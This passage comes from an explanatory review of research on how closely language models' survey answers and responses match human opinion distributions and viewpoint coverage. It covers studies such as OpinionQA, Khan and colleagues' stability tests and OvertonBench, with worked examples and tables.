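A guess spread almost evenly over the answer options closely matches any population whose opinions are also spread out. In the first paper, Mongolia had a surprisingly high match with DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers suggested that the model had picked up indirect signals from regional media. *Speak vs. Know* found a simpler explanation. Mongolia ranked second of the 66 for a model that had seen almost no Mongolian text, because Mongolians' survey answers are themselves spread almost evenly over the options.

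*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) included an even split across the answer options as a baseline. It used 59 four-option questions about economics from a 2019 Pew survey, with the US public and six groups within it as reference populations. Converted to OpinionQA's scale, the even split scores 0.81. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.91 when asked to estimate the percentages, which roughly halves the error.

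The researchers also had smaller open models answer each question 100 times in their own words, as individual survey participants, and an LLM judge assigned each reply to an option. The three models with post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, scored between 0.77 and 0.81, no better or barely better than an even split. The versions without post-training scored 0.85 to 0.86. Post-training generally improved the models' estimates of how opinion divides but made the answers they gave as participants more alike.

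Some of the mismatch seems to be overconfidence. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, adjusted the temperature of a small Llama model, which spreads out its probabilities without changing which answers rank highest. Using a single temperature for all OpinionQA questions cut the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.17. Training the model on people's answers cut it to 0.13 on questions it hadn't seen. Adjusting the temperature therefore achieved roughly half the gain without teaching the model anything about what people think on particular issues.

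A model may produce accurate percentages because its training data included a published poll, so survey questions first asked after that data ends are a stricter test.

### When people are most divided

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared people's choices with models' advice rather than their opinions. They converted statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action. For example, someone who is upset with another person might have to decide whether to try to see things from that person's side. For each dilemma, ten people chose the action they thought was better. The researchers then asked 25 models for advice, 20 times each, and an LLM judge recorded which action each reply recommended. The gap is the difference between the share of people and the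 share of replies favouring an action. With two options, this equals total variation distance.

The gap was largest where people were most divided. When they split about evenly, it was close to 50 percentage points for many models, the largest possible in that case. Much of this is arithmetic, because a model that always recommends the same action will be 50 points off when people split evenly but only 10 points off when it sides with nine people out of ten. But the study does establish that the models are consistent. On evenly divided dilemmas, an average of more than 91% of a model's replies recommended the same action. Agreement among ten models from different families never fell below 83%, so a user who asked a second assistant would rarely get different advice.

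The researchers told the models to commit to one action, which ruled out the balanced answers an assistant might otherwise give. The percentages of people choosing each action are also approximate, because ten people answered each dilemma. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the gap between models and people as a diagnostic and do not argue that an assistant should draw its advice at random from the population's views. The case for matching people is stronger where nearly everyone agrees, but some leading models still recommended the opposite action in 15–20% of those dilemmas.

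### What a close match can hide

A model can match the population overall and still be wrong about every group within it. If a model swaps the answers of two equally sized groups, one 80% in favour and the other 20%, it scores a perfect 1.00 overall but only 0.40 for each group. Wu and Bodhwani present this case as a mathematical possibility, but something similar happens in practice.

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, described people from up to 687 narrow demographic groups to a set of models that included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The groups combined country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. For each group, the models answered World Values Survey questions about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust. The median accuracy across 164 combinations of model, question and method was 0.83, on the same scale as OpinionQA's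 score. That sounds respectable, but giving every group the same average answer did at least as well in 157 of the 164 cases.

To test whether the models captured the differences between groups, the researchers measured how far apart each pair of groups was in their real answers and in the model's versions, then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. A correlation of 1 would mean the model put the pairs in the right order, and about 0 would mean its order was unrelated to the real one. The median was 0.06. Some of the shortfall probably comes from noise in the human data, since such narrow groups can contain few respondents. But fine-tuning on Mexican survey answers showed the same pattern, moving the models' average answer closer to Mexico's without making them better, on average, at representing the differences among Mexicans.

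A close match can also leave out a minority. In the school-phone example, a model that answered 60/40/0 would score 0.95 without ever giving the answer that one person in ten chose. *RADIUS* (Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 1,000 survey respondents with different personas. On a question about how often people choose foods because they are healthy, the total variation distance was only 0.19, which corresponds to an OpinionQA score of about 0.93. Yet no simulated respondent gave either of the two rarest answers, which 51 of 2,537 real people had chosen. Another answer was chosen by 12% of real people but only 0.5% of simulated respondents.

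The simulation also got the most popular answer to that question wrong. RADIUS is a set of measures designed to catch such errors by scoring the ranking of answers separately from their shares. One measure checks whether the simulation's top answer is also people's top answer, or statistically tied with it, and a second compares the whole ranking. Total variation distance and a significance test compare the shares.

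Comparing only rankings is too lenient, because a 51/49 split and a 99/1 split put the options in the same order. On a question about same-sex relations, 55% of people chose the option at one end of the scale and 35% chose the option at the other. The simulation put 99.8% at the first end and still got the top answer right. Comparing rankings and comparing shares can also favour different methods. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US study, the personas identified the top answer 67–77% of the time, against 45% for a simple statistical baseline. But the baseline's shares were closer to the survey's, with a total variation distance of 0.25 against 0.31 to 0.38 for the personas. A business choosing which product to launch may care most about the ranking, but somebody estimating how many people would object to a policy needs the shares.

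Scoring questions one at a time doesn't measure how opinions go together. Suppose 60 of 100 people want a full phone ban and 60 want school uniforms. Anywhere from 20 to 60 people could want both, so a model could match each total while getting the overlap badly wrong. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested how well models match the relationships between answers, using 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. For every pair of questions, they calculated the correlation between the groups' average answers, once from people's answers and once from a model's. Fine-tuning the model on Reddit posts by members of each group brought it closer to people's answers on individual questions than prompting the original model to answer as a group member. Prompting did slightly better on the correlations, but neither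 method came close to the human pattern. Because the correlations use group averages, they show whether groups that are stricter on one question are also stricter on another, but not whether a model reproduces the combinations of views that individuals hold.

### Does steering bring a model closer to a group?

A user or researcher can steer a model by telling it to answer as a Republican, for example, or as someone from China. Its answers will usually change, but not necessarily towards the group's real views. To find out, researchers need to compare the group's measured answers with at least the model's unsteered answers, its steered answers, and the general population's answers. Steering has helped if the steered answers are closer to the group's than the unsteered ones are. It has added real information about the group only if the steered answers are also closer to the group's than the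 general population's are, because anyone with the overall survey results could use those as a guess.

Suppose a survey of teenagers finds that 20% want a full phone ban, 50% a lessons-only ban and 30% no ban. Model Q's answers usually split 60/30/10 across these options, which scores 0.70 against the survey. If Q always answers "no ban" when told to respond as a teenager, its answers shift in the right direction but too far, and the score falls to 0.55. A shift to 10/50/40 would raise the score to 0.90.

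Durmus and colleagues found this kind of overshoot when they asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians answered "morally unacceptable". The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% without steering and 73.9% when asked how someone from Russia would respond, so its error on that option grew from about 30 percentage points to 43. With the Russian prompt, it gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose it.

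Averaged over many questions, steering a model towards a group usually brings its answers closer to the group's. Santurkar and colleagues steered models towards 22 US groups and saw modest gains for most, but the models that had matched some groups better than others still did. Their method shows steering at its best, because they tried three prompts for each question and kept whichever came closest to the group's answers, which requires already having those answers.

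Newer models respond more strongly to being told to answer as a person from a particular country. In Liu, Kaneko and Chu's study of global opinion, telling GPT-5 to answer as a person from China raised its score for China from 0.835 to 0.895, and doing the same for Germany raised its score for Germany from 0.883 to 0.913. Asking in the country's main language also helped in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. Durmus and colleagues found no benefit from changing the language in 2023, when they tested one model in three languages and used the probabilities it assigned to answer letters instead of percentages it stated.

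Few of these studies compare steering with a simple guess, which can be hard to beat. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), an even split across the answer options had an average distance of 0.363 from the groups' answers, while predicting that everyone in a group chose its most common answer had a distance of 0.707. A model could therefore correctly identify every group's most common answer and still do worse than an even split. In *SimBench* (2025), a larger benchmark of group-level simulation, models performed worst on religious and ideological groups.

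*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked them to predict a particular group's answers. In 382 cases where the group differed from the nation by more than sampling noise, the models adjusted the national figure in the right direction 79–83% of the time, with half credit for leaving it unchanged. A statistical model that added each group's usual departure from the national figure scored 77%. A competing model sold by Imam's company scored 84%, but its lead over the Claude models could be due to chance. The test shows that current models can predict some of the ways groups differ, though on familiar kinds of question they do not do much better than estimates based on past surveys.

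A model can get the direction of a difference between groups right but exaggerate its size. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured how much of the variation in answers group membership explains, both for people and for models playing individual respondents. Politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. The four models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, exaggerated such links for nearly every question and group, and the more capable models did so at least as much as the smallest.

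Other studies differ on whether models exaggerate or understate the differences between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models roughly doubled these differences, while models without post-training shrank them to about 70% of their real size. In da Silva and colleagues' tests, most models made the differences too small. The studies used different groups, questions and ways of obtaining answers, so a result from one setup doesn't reliably predict the result from another.

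The size of the differences matters most when someone uses a model to decide which group to target. Chen and colleagues simulated that decision and found that the models would have picked the wrong group in 50–72% of cases.

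## Do survey scores describe how a model behaves?

Researchers often use survey match to make claims about a model itself, for example that it reflects American views or leans to the left. Such claims assume that the score would stay about the same if someone asked the questions slightly differently. In the school-phone example, suppose a model always picks the first option, so that its answers depend only on the order of the list and not on anything about phones. When the full ban is listed first, it gives the same answers as Model P and scores 0.75, but when the list is reversed, it always answers "no ban" and scores 0.25.

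### Three assumptions behind survey scores

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions that researchers make when they use surveys to decide which culture a model resembles. They assume that a model's answers stay stable when the test format changes, that its answers on a few issues predict its answers on others, and that a prompt can reliably make it answer like people from a particular country. The study covered five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

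To test *stability*, the researchers took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered on a four-point scale. They reversed the order of the options and, separately, had the models reply with either an option's number or its full text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore easily mistake a formatting effect for a cultural difference.

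Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences in a practical task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs into pairs that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models rated them. The researchers varied whether a model compared the letters or rated each separately, whether it explained its reasoning first, how many points the scale had, and whether it played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Across six value dimensions, 14 of the 24 tests found a statistically significant shift. The largest came from asking for reasoning, which changed ratings for long-term versus short-term orientation by 0.77 on a range from −1 to 1. A model that reasons first is doing a somewhat different task, however, so a different rating need not be a sign of instability.

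To test *extrapolation*, the researchers had the models answer a 24-question survey as people from 65 countries, with each model covering 13 of them. The survey scores countries on six cultural dimensions. The researchers grouped similar countries using all six dimensions, then regrouped them using every smaller set of dimensions. Groups based on only one or two dimensions matched the six-dimension groups little better than chance. Real people's answers showed the same pattern, so the result is not peculiar to language models and is a reason not to judge any culture on a few issues.

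Other studies provide more direct evidence that a model's match on one topic is a poor guide to its match on another. Santurkar and colleagues found that the demographic group a model matched best overall was also its best match on only 39–62% of individual topics, depending on the model. Even the generally liberal text-davinci-003 came closest to conservatives on religion. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven newer models with survey answers. A reasoning version of Qwen3 had the best match on religion but the second-worst on immigration.

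To test *steering*, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. An automatically optimized prompt, which drew on real answers to half of the questions, reduced the ratio to 1.94. Even then, another country's answers were on average a better guide to a country's opinions than a steered model's answers. This is compatible with the finding that steering usually brings a model closer to a group, because a model can move closer and still be far away. Part of the distance may come from comparing national averages, which tend to lie near the middle of a scale, with a model's choice of a single option, which can land at either end.

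### How a narrow test can mislead

Khan and colleagues then showed how the design of a test can produce a striking conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues had asked models to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Their prompts required a choice, so the model could not answer that the lives were equally valuable.

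Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make similar comparisons among 11 countries using two response scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose "no preference" every time, so all 11 countries received the same score.

Neither scale is obviously the right one. A forced choice may expose a tendency that would matter if a system had to allocate something scarce, whereas a neutral option shows how the model answers when it doesn't have to choose. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of repeating Mazeika and colleagues' statistical method, so they did not directly test the original estimates. But a researcher who used only one scale could honestly report either a hierarchy of nationalities or perfect equality, depending on the scale.

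### Is the noise larger than the differences between models?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much of the variation in models' answers comes from the test. They used the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries on the two dimensions described earlier (traditional to secular-rational, and survival to self-expression). A previous study by Tao and colleagues had placed five GPT models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad put the same ten survey questions to 12 models, ranging from small open ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and calculated three standard deviations for each question:

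- *Sampling noise* is the variation in one model's answers when it receives an identical prompt ten times.
- *Prompt noise* is the variation in one model's answers across 30 versions of the accompanying instructions. These combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being".
- *Signal* is the variation between the 12 models' average answers.

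They then divided the noise by the signal:

noise-to-signal ratio = (sampling noise + prompt noise) / signal

Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point scale have a sampling noise of 0.5 and a prompt noise of 1.0, while the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1.2. The ratio of total noise to standard deviation is (0.5 + 1.0)/1.2 = 1.25. When this ratio is above 1, asking the question once cannot reliably distinguish that model from the average model.

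The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that had enough valid answers (42%), and the median was 0.87. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's on only two, so a more capable model isn't necessarily steadier. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. When the researchers asked about "the role of God" instead of using the survey's own "How important is God", the median ratio for that question rose from 0.95 to 1.45.

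This ratio is a strict test because adding the two kinds of noise overstates their combined size if they are independent, and averaging over many prompts would reduce both. The ratio can also be high because the models agree, which shrinks the signal. One model can be unstable even when the ratio is low for most models. The question about whether homosexuality is justifiable had a median ratio of only 0.57, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer under 25 of 29 alternative prompts.

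All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map still fell in its self-expressive half, including four developed in China. GPT-4o's position was close to the average that Tao and colleagues had reported for GPT models. Noise that makes it hard to rank models has much less effect on a finding that they all lean the same way. But the lean was clear only for self-expression. On the other dimension, six models fell on the secular side and four on the traditional side. All the questions were in English, so the study can't show whether the Chinese models would answer differently in Chinese.

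### Three ways to read a model's answers

Researchers can take a model's distribution from the probabilities of the option letters (first-token probabilities), as OpinionQA does, or from percentages that the model states. They can also ask the same question many times and count the answers, which is called repeated sampling. These methods can give very different results for the same model. Model P always argues for a full phone ban, but it might still be able to report that opinion divides 60/30/10. If it stated those percentages, it would score 1.00, while repeated sampling would give it 0.75. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found a similar gap when a Llama model was asked about travel destinations. The model's stated distribution covered about 35 places, but its choices were far more concentrated when it named one destination at a time. The Jensen–Shannon divergence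 between the two results was 0.61–0.64, where 1 would mean no overlap.

First-token probabilities are quick to obtain from open models, but companies often return probabilities for only the most likely next tokens. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) had access to only the top five for OpenAI's models. A chatbot may also begin its reply with words such as "My answer is", and then the first-token probabilities of the answer letters reveal little about which one it will choose.

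*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods using 32 million simulated answers from ten open models. It reversed the options and switched between letters and full text to test whether the models' answers agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the largest models scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.60 with stated percentages, and 0.74 when they wrote one of the permitted options. Stated percentages were among the best methods for matching groups' answers. *SimBench* likewise found that they outperformed first-token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model it tested.

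Both studies measured how well models predict people's answers, though. A method that improves those predictions may not be the best way to find out which views a model expresses to users. Repeated sampling is closer to what happens in practice.

A model's survey score can also depend on how its replies are sampled. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put World Values Survey questions to four small open models. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled many replies, its mean squared difference from Americans' average answers was 0.022, similar to the differences between Western countries (0.009 to 0.024). When the model reasoned but always produced its most probable text, the difference was 0.188, more than twice the gap between Germany and Iran. Libovický found that a stable estimate took about 100 samples, while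 most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

The setup with the closest average match also had unusually strong correlations between answers to different questions. Libovický measured these by treating each run as one respondent. The model's correlation pattern was 1.62 away from Americans', while any two countries' patterns were at most 0.95 apart.

### What happens to refusals?

A model may also decline to choose, but OpinionQA's main score excludes refusals. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 gave the "refused" option a probability of only about 2%, close to the 1.5% of people who refused. Its developers had encouraged it to avoid taking sides on contentious issues. But when only option letters can be scored, a model can't explain why it won't choose.

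Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested ten models on the Political Compass Test, which asks people to agree or disagree with 62 statements and has no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed had pressed models to choose. Without that pressure, four of the ten models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave none for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 argued for both sides and only 6 were outright refusals. Model R's two-sided replies about phones would also count as invalid.

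Models also tend to refuse to answer the questions that divide people most. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, a Llama model refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion under every prompt, and the Arabic-focused AceGPT refused to answer questions about national pride, so the researchers could not place either model on the map. They warn against recording a refusal as an answer with zero variation, because that would make the model look perfectly stable.

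Dropping questions that some models don't answer makes models easier to compare but changes what the score covers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) removed eight questions that at least one model had not answered. Most of the eight were about controversial topics or specific institutions, so the remaining questions were probably an easier test of whether models match people who disagree with each other.

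### Do multiple-choice answers predict what a model writes?

Röttger and colleagues compared models' multiple-choice answers with longer pieces of writing, such as blog posts, on the same 62 statements. They told the models to take a clear stance in both cases. GPT-3.5 usually agreed with 19 of the statements in the multiple-choice test but usually disagreed with them in its writing. A Mistral model did the same on 23. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any statement, which suggests that models are more likely to agree in a multiple-choice format, whatever the statement. The written answers also varied with the wording of the request, with GPT-3.5 taking both sides on 13 statements and Mistral on 10.

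Those models are old, and asking for an opinion piece is still an artificial test. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used 104 real questions that people had asked chatbots or posted on advice forums. Each question had five possible replies, which earlier research had linked to particular values or personality traits using 681 people's judgments. Song and colleagues measured how likely eight open models were to produce each reply, ranked the values and traits by those likelihoods, and compared the rankings with those from standard questionnaires.

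Models' scores on long and short questionnaires agreed well, with average rank correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality. The correlations between their questionnaire scores and their replies were only 0.11 to 0.31. People's questionnaire scores, by contrast, helped predict which replies they found similar to their own thinking.

One explanation is that questionnaires make it obvious what they measure. When the researchers made personality items less transparent, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps conversations going, the models' answers became less consistent. The researchers also told models to answer as a member of a particular group, such as an older or a right-wing person. This generally moved the models' questionnaire answers toward that group's real values, but their likely replies to everyday questions showed no such pattern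 overall.

Song and colleagues measured the probabilities of prewritten replies, so their results may not hold for text that models write freely. They also studied values and personality, not policy opinions. Still, the study gives little reason to assume that a close match on surveys will carry over to ordinary conversations.

### Which survey findings can researchers rely on?

Defenders of fixed-choice tests argue that they make large studies practical. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed millions of answers, which would have required too much computation with long replies. It also cites earlier work by Rozado, who found that models leaned the same way politically across different tests. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support Rozado's finding. Rewording the instructions moved GPT-3.5 and Mistral by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald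 Trump on the political compass, but both models stayed in its left-libertarian quarter.

Santurkar and colleagues checked OpinionQA in a similar way. They shuffled the answer options and, on 500 questions, added instructions or a sample answer. They point out that people are also sensitive to wording and order. The gap between OpenAI's original and feedback-trained models persisted; with shuffled options, for example, davinci scored 0.804 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.682. The ranking of the four models without such training changed with the prompt. Davinci was last among them with the standard prompt, at 0.793, and first with a sample answer, at 0.852. The checks therefore support the conclusion about training on human feedback better than they support fine comparisons between models. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether multiple-choice results would carry over to conversation.

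A survey score is worth reporting if researchers also provide the following:

- **The full procedure.** This includes the exact wording, the options and the method of reading answers. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design in advance, so that researchers can't pick the version with the most striking result.
- **The spread across formats.** Researchers should reword the instructions, reverse the options and, where relevant, add or remove a neutral answer. If these changes move a score by more than the gap between two models, the study can't rank them.
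- **Enough repeated answers.** Libovický's figure of about 100 is a reasonable starting point for sampled answers.
- **Refusals for each question.** Readers also need to know which questions the researchers dropped.
- **Comparison scores.** An even split across the options and the distance between real populations, both calculated on the same questions, show whether a score is high or low.
- **Open-ended replies, for any claim about behaviour.** The requests should resemble those of the users in question. Without this check, the score supports a claim only about how the model answers that survey.

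## How many viewpoints does a response cover?

Viewpoint coverage scores a reply by the share of distinct viewpoints on a question whose holders feel the reply represents them, so it suits the aim of Overton pluralism. Presenting two views in its replies does not raise Model R's survey match score.

To calculate coverage, researchers need a list of viewpoints. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) used an existing list for its test, which paired 3,132 situations, such as taking down the website 4chan, with relevant values, such as free speech. A language model trained to recognize when one text implies another judged how many of the listed values each response reflected. The result depends on who compiled the list, and the test doesn't check whether people who hold a value think the response represents it fairly.

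### From votes to a score

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built OvertonBench, a benchmark that takes both the viewpoints and the judgments from people. They had first tried to match texts automatically, but the method failed on long texts and on sentences that made several claims.

1. Participants write their own view on a question in 75 to 300 characters.
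2. They read one response from each of eight models, in random order, and rate each from 1 to 5 on the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?"
3. They vote "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements that other participants wrote.
4. An algorithm sorts people with similar votes into opinion clusters, and each cluster stands for one viewpoint.
5. The researchers average each cluster's ratings of a response. If the average is at least 4 ("mostly represented"), the response covers that viewpoint.

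The algorithm comes from Polis, an online tool for mapping opinion in large groups. The number of clusters isn't fixed. The algorithm starts a new cluster for people who are far from all the existing ones and merges clusters that are very similar. It uses only votes, so forming the groups doesn't require demographic data.

For a question with K clusters, let cₖ be 1 if the response covers cluster k and 0 if it doesn't, and let wₖ be the share of participants in that cluster. Then

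coverage = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K) / K

weighted coverage = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_Kc_K

A model's overall score is its average across all questions. The unweighted version follows the definition of Overton pluralism, in which every reasonable view counts equally. Poole-Dayan and colleagues added the weighted version so that leaving out a very rare view would lower a model's score less than leaving out a common one.

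In the school-phone example, the three positions are the clusters, and the ratings can serve as answers to the question about representation.

| | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that a reply covers | Full ban | One, drawn at 60/30/10 | Full ban and lessons-only ban |
| Coverage | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Weighted coverage | 0.60 | 0.46 on average | 0.90 |

Q's weighted figure is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. R, which came last on survey match, comes first here. Q does no better than P on the unweighted measure and worse on the weighted one.

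R only just reaches the threshold, though. If one person in ten in each of the two groups it satisfies had given it a 3 instead of a 4, both averages would fall to 3.9 and R's coverage would drop to zero. P, which pleases one group completely and the other two not at all, would then have higher coverage than R.

### What the study found

Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to census figures on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were about political issues such as gun control. The other 45 came from PRISM and were about values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each participant answered three questions and rated all eight models' responses to them, for a total of 28,992 ratings.

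Coverage ranged from 0.350 for Google's Gemma 3 to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3 (the paper's abstract gives the range as 0.35–0.41). Gemma 3 was the only model that differed significantly from the average, so the scores don't support ranking the other seven. All eight models are now out of date.

The researchers also pooled the models' eight responses to each question, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of them covered it. Pooled coverage was 0.69, or 0.77 when weighted. This suggests that different models miss different views, although an ordinary user wouldn't read eight answers to one question.

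The models often failed to cover even the largest cluster of participants. A model that covered only that cluster on every question would have a weighted score of 0.524. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.530, and the other seven models scored between 0.429 and 0.519. On gun control, for instance, 61% of participants belonged to a cluster that wanted stricter laws, but seven of the eight models covered none of the six clusters. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two, which together contained 66% of participants.

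Results also depended heavily on the type of question. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest coverage (0.358) and DeepSeek V3 the lowest (0.219). On the PRISM questions, DeepSeek V3 came first (0.492) and o4-mini came second to last (0.395). In an earlier workshop version of the study, with 100 participants and 30 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues ranked o4-mini first overall. That version used only political questions and sorted people by whether they chose a liberal, conservative or neutral position. The mix of questions and the definition of a viewpoint can both change which model looks most pluralistic.

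### How many people stand behind a viewpoint?

The 1,208 participants answered three questions each, so about 60 people rated the responses to any one question. A view held by 5% of them is represented by about three raters. The average question had nearly eight clusters, and the largest cluster held 52% of participants on average, which leaves about four people in each of the others.

In an example from Poole-Dayan and colleagues about whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions, 49 people wanted strict rules, 8 wanted to let companies emit, and 3 wanted regulation that took account of the economy. The response from o4-mini favoured strict rules, which covered the view of the 49. Llama 4 Maverick recommended a balanced approach, which covered only the view of the 3. Each model covered one of the three viewpoints, so both get an unweighted score of 0.33. When viewpoints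 are weighted by the number of people who hold them, o4-mini scores 0.82 and Llama 4 Maverick scores 0.05.

The paper's question-by-question results list a fourth cluster for what appears to be the same question, and the clusters' shares of participants imply that it contained one person. Counting that cluster lowers both unweighted scores to 0.25. A one-person cluster can also raise a score. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coverage of 0.25 came from a single cluster with 1.7% of participants, or one person out of about 60. OvertonBench doesn't check whether a cluster's view is reasonable by Sorensen and colleagues' standard.

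Small clusters make the scores noisy and can also bias them. Suppose every person, whatever their view, is equally likely to rate a response 2, 3, 4 or 5, so the true average in every group is 3.5. A cluster of one person would still reach the threshold of 4 half the time, a cluster of three 31% of the time, and a cluster of 50 about once in a thousand attempts. The response would therefore seem to serve tiny minorities and neglect the majority, even though all the groups liked it equally.

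This may help explain why seven models fell below the largest-viewpoint baseline. In the actual ratings, larger clusters gave slightly higher averages (a correlation of 0.25), so the responses didn't neglect majorities. Pooling adds to the problem by giving a small cluster eight chances to reach the threshold by luck.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested thresholds from 3.6 to 3.9, but none above 4. The same three models still ranked highest across all 60 questions. But the median rank agreement with the original order (Kendall's tau) was 0.64, which means that about 5 of the 28 pairs of models switched order.

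They also checked whether the clusters reflect real differences of opinion. People approved of 85% of the statements by members of their own cluster and 49% of the statements by others. Some of that gap arises because the algorithm used the same votes to group people. On a separate measure of distinctness, where 1 would mean perfect separation, the clusters averaged 0.38, so neighbouring clusters overlapped. An algorithm that gives outliers their own clusters may also treat careless voting as a rare view.

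### Does a neutral answer cover more views?

Developers often aim for political neutrality, which people could easily confuse with coverage. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymized responses from 24 models, two at a time, and judged their partisan slant on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, and made users more satisfied.

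A neutral answer can still leave out most viewpoints. If a chatbot recommended banning phones only during lessons, supporters and opponents of a full ban might both see that as a fair compromise, but it would represent the views of only 30 people in 100.

OvertonBench and the slant study share seven models and 15 questions. Among those seven models, the ones people saw as more neutral tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.41). Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe this as a potential trade-off, but seven models are too few to establish one. The standard 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off, no relationship, or more neutral models having higher coverage.

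The results for o4-mini suggest another explanation. It had the highest coverage of the seven models, and the slant study ranked it second most slanted. On the carbon question, its coverage came from agreeing with the majority. An answer that takes the popular side can satisfy a large cluster and look slanted without presenting more views than other answers do. The two definitions don't require a trade-off, because a response that set out every position fairly could score well on both.

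### Can a language model replace the raters?

Repeating a large human study for every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. They gave this LLM judge a participant's written view and that participant's ratings of the other seven models' responses to the same question. They used it only on the 15 political questions.

The judge's predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the person's seven other ratings gave an error of 0.70, so the judge improved little on the ratings alone. In a trial on 250 ratings from the pilot study, Gemini's error was 1.05 points when given only the person's written view and 1.38 when given only their demographics. The judge can therefore score a new model on questions for which people have already rated several others, but researchers would still have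 to collect ratings for any new question first.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between coverage scores based on the judge and those based on human ratings. To get this figure, they replaced the human ratings of one model with predictions, kept the human ratings of the other seven, and compared the new ranking with the original. They repeated this for each model and averaged the results.

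This method almost guarantees a high correlation, because seven of the eight scores in each comparison still come from people. Even if the judge put each replaced model in a random position, the average correlation would be about 0.84.

A stricter test is whether the eight predicted scores rank the models in the same order as the eight human scores. The paper doesn't report this rank correlation, but readers can calculate it from the scores it lists.

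| | Human score | Human rank | Predicted score | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 1 | 0.299 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 2 | 0.262 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.289 | 3 | 0.226 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.282 | 4 | 0.292 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 5 | 0.197 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 6 | 0.254 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 7 | 0.329 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 8 | 0.224 | 7 |

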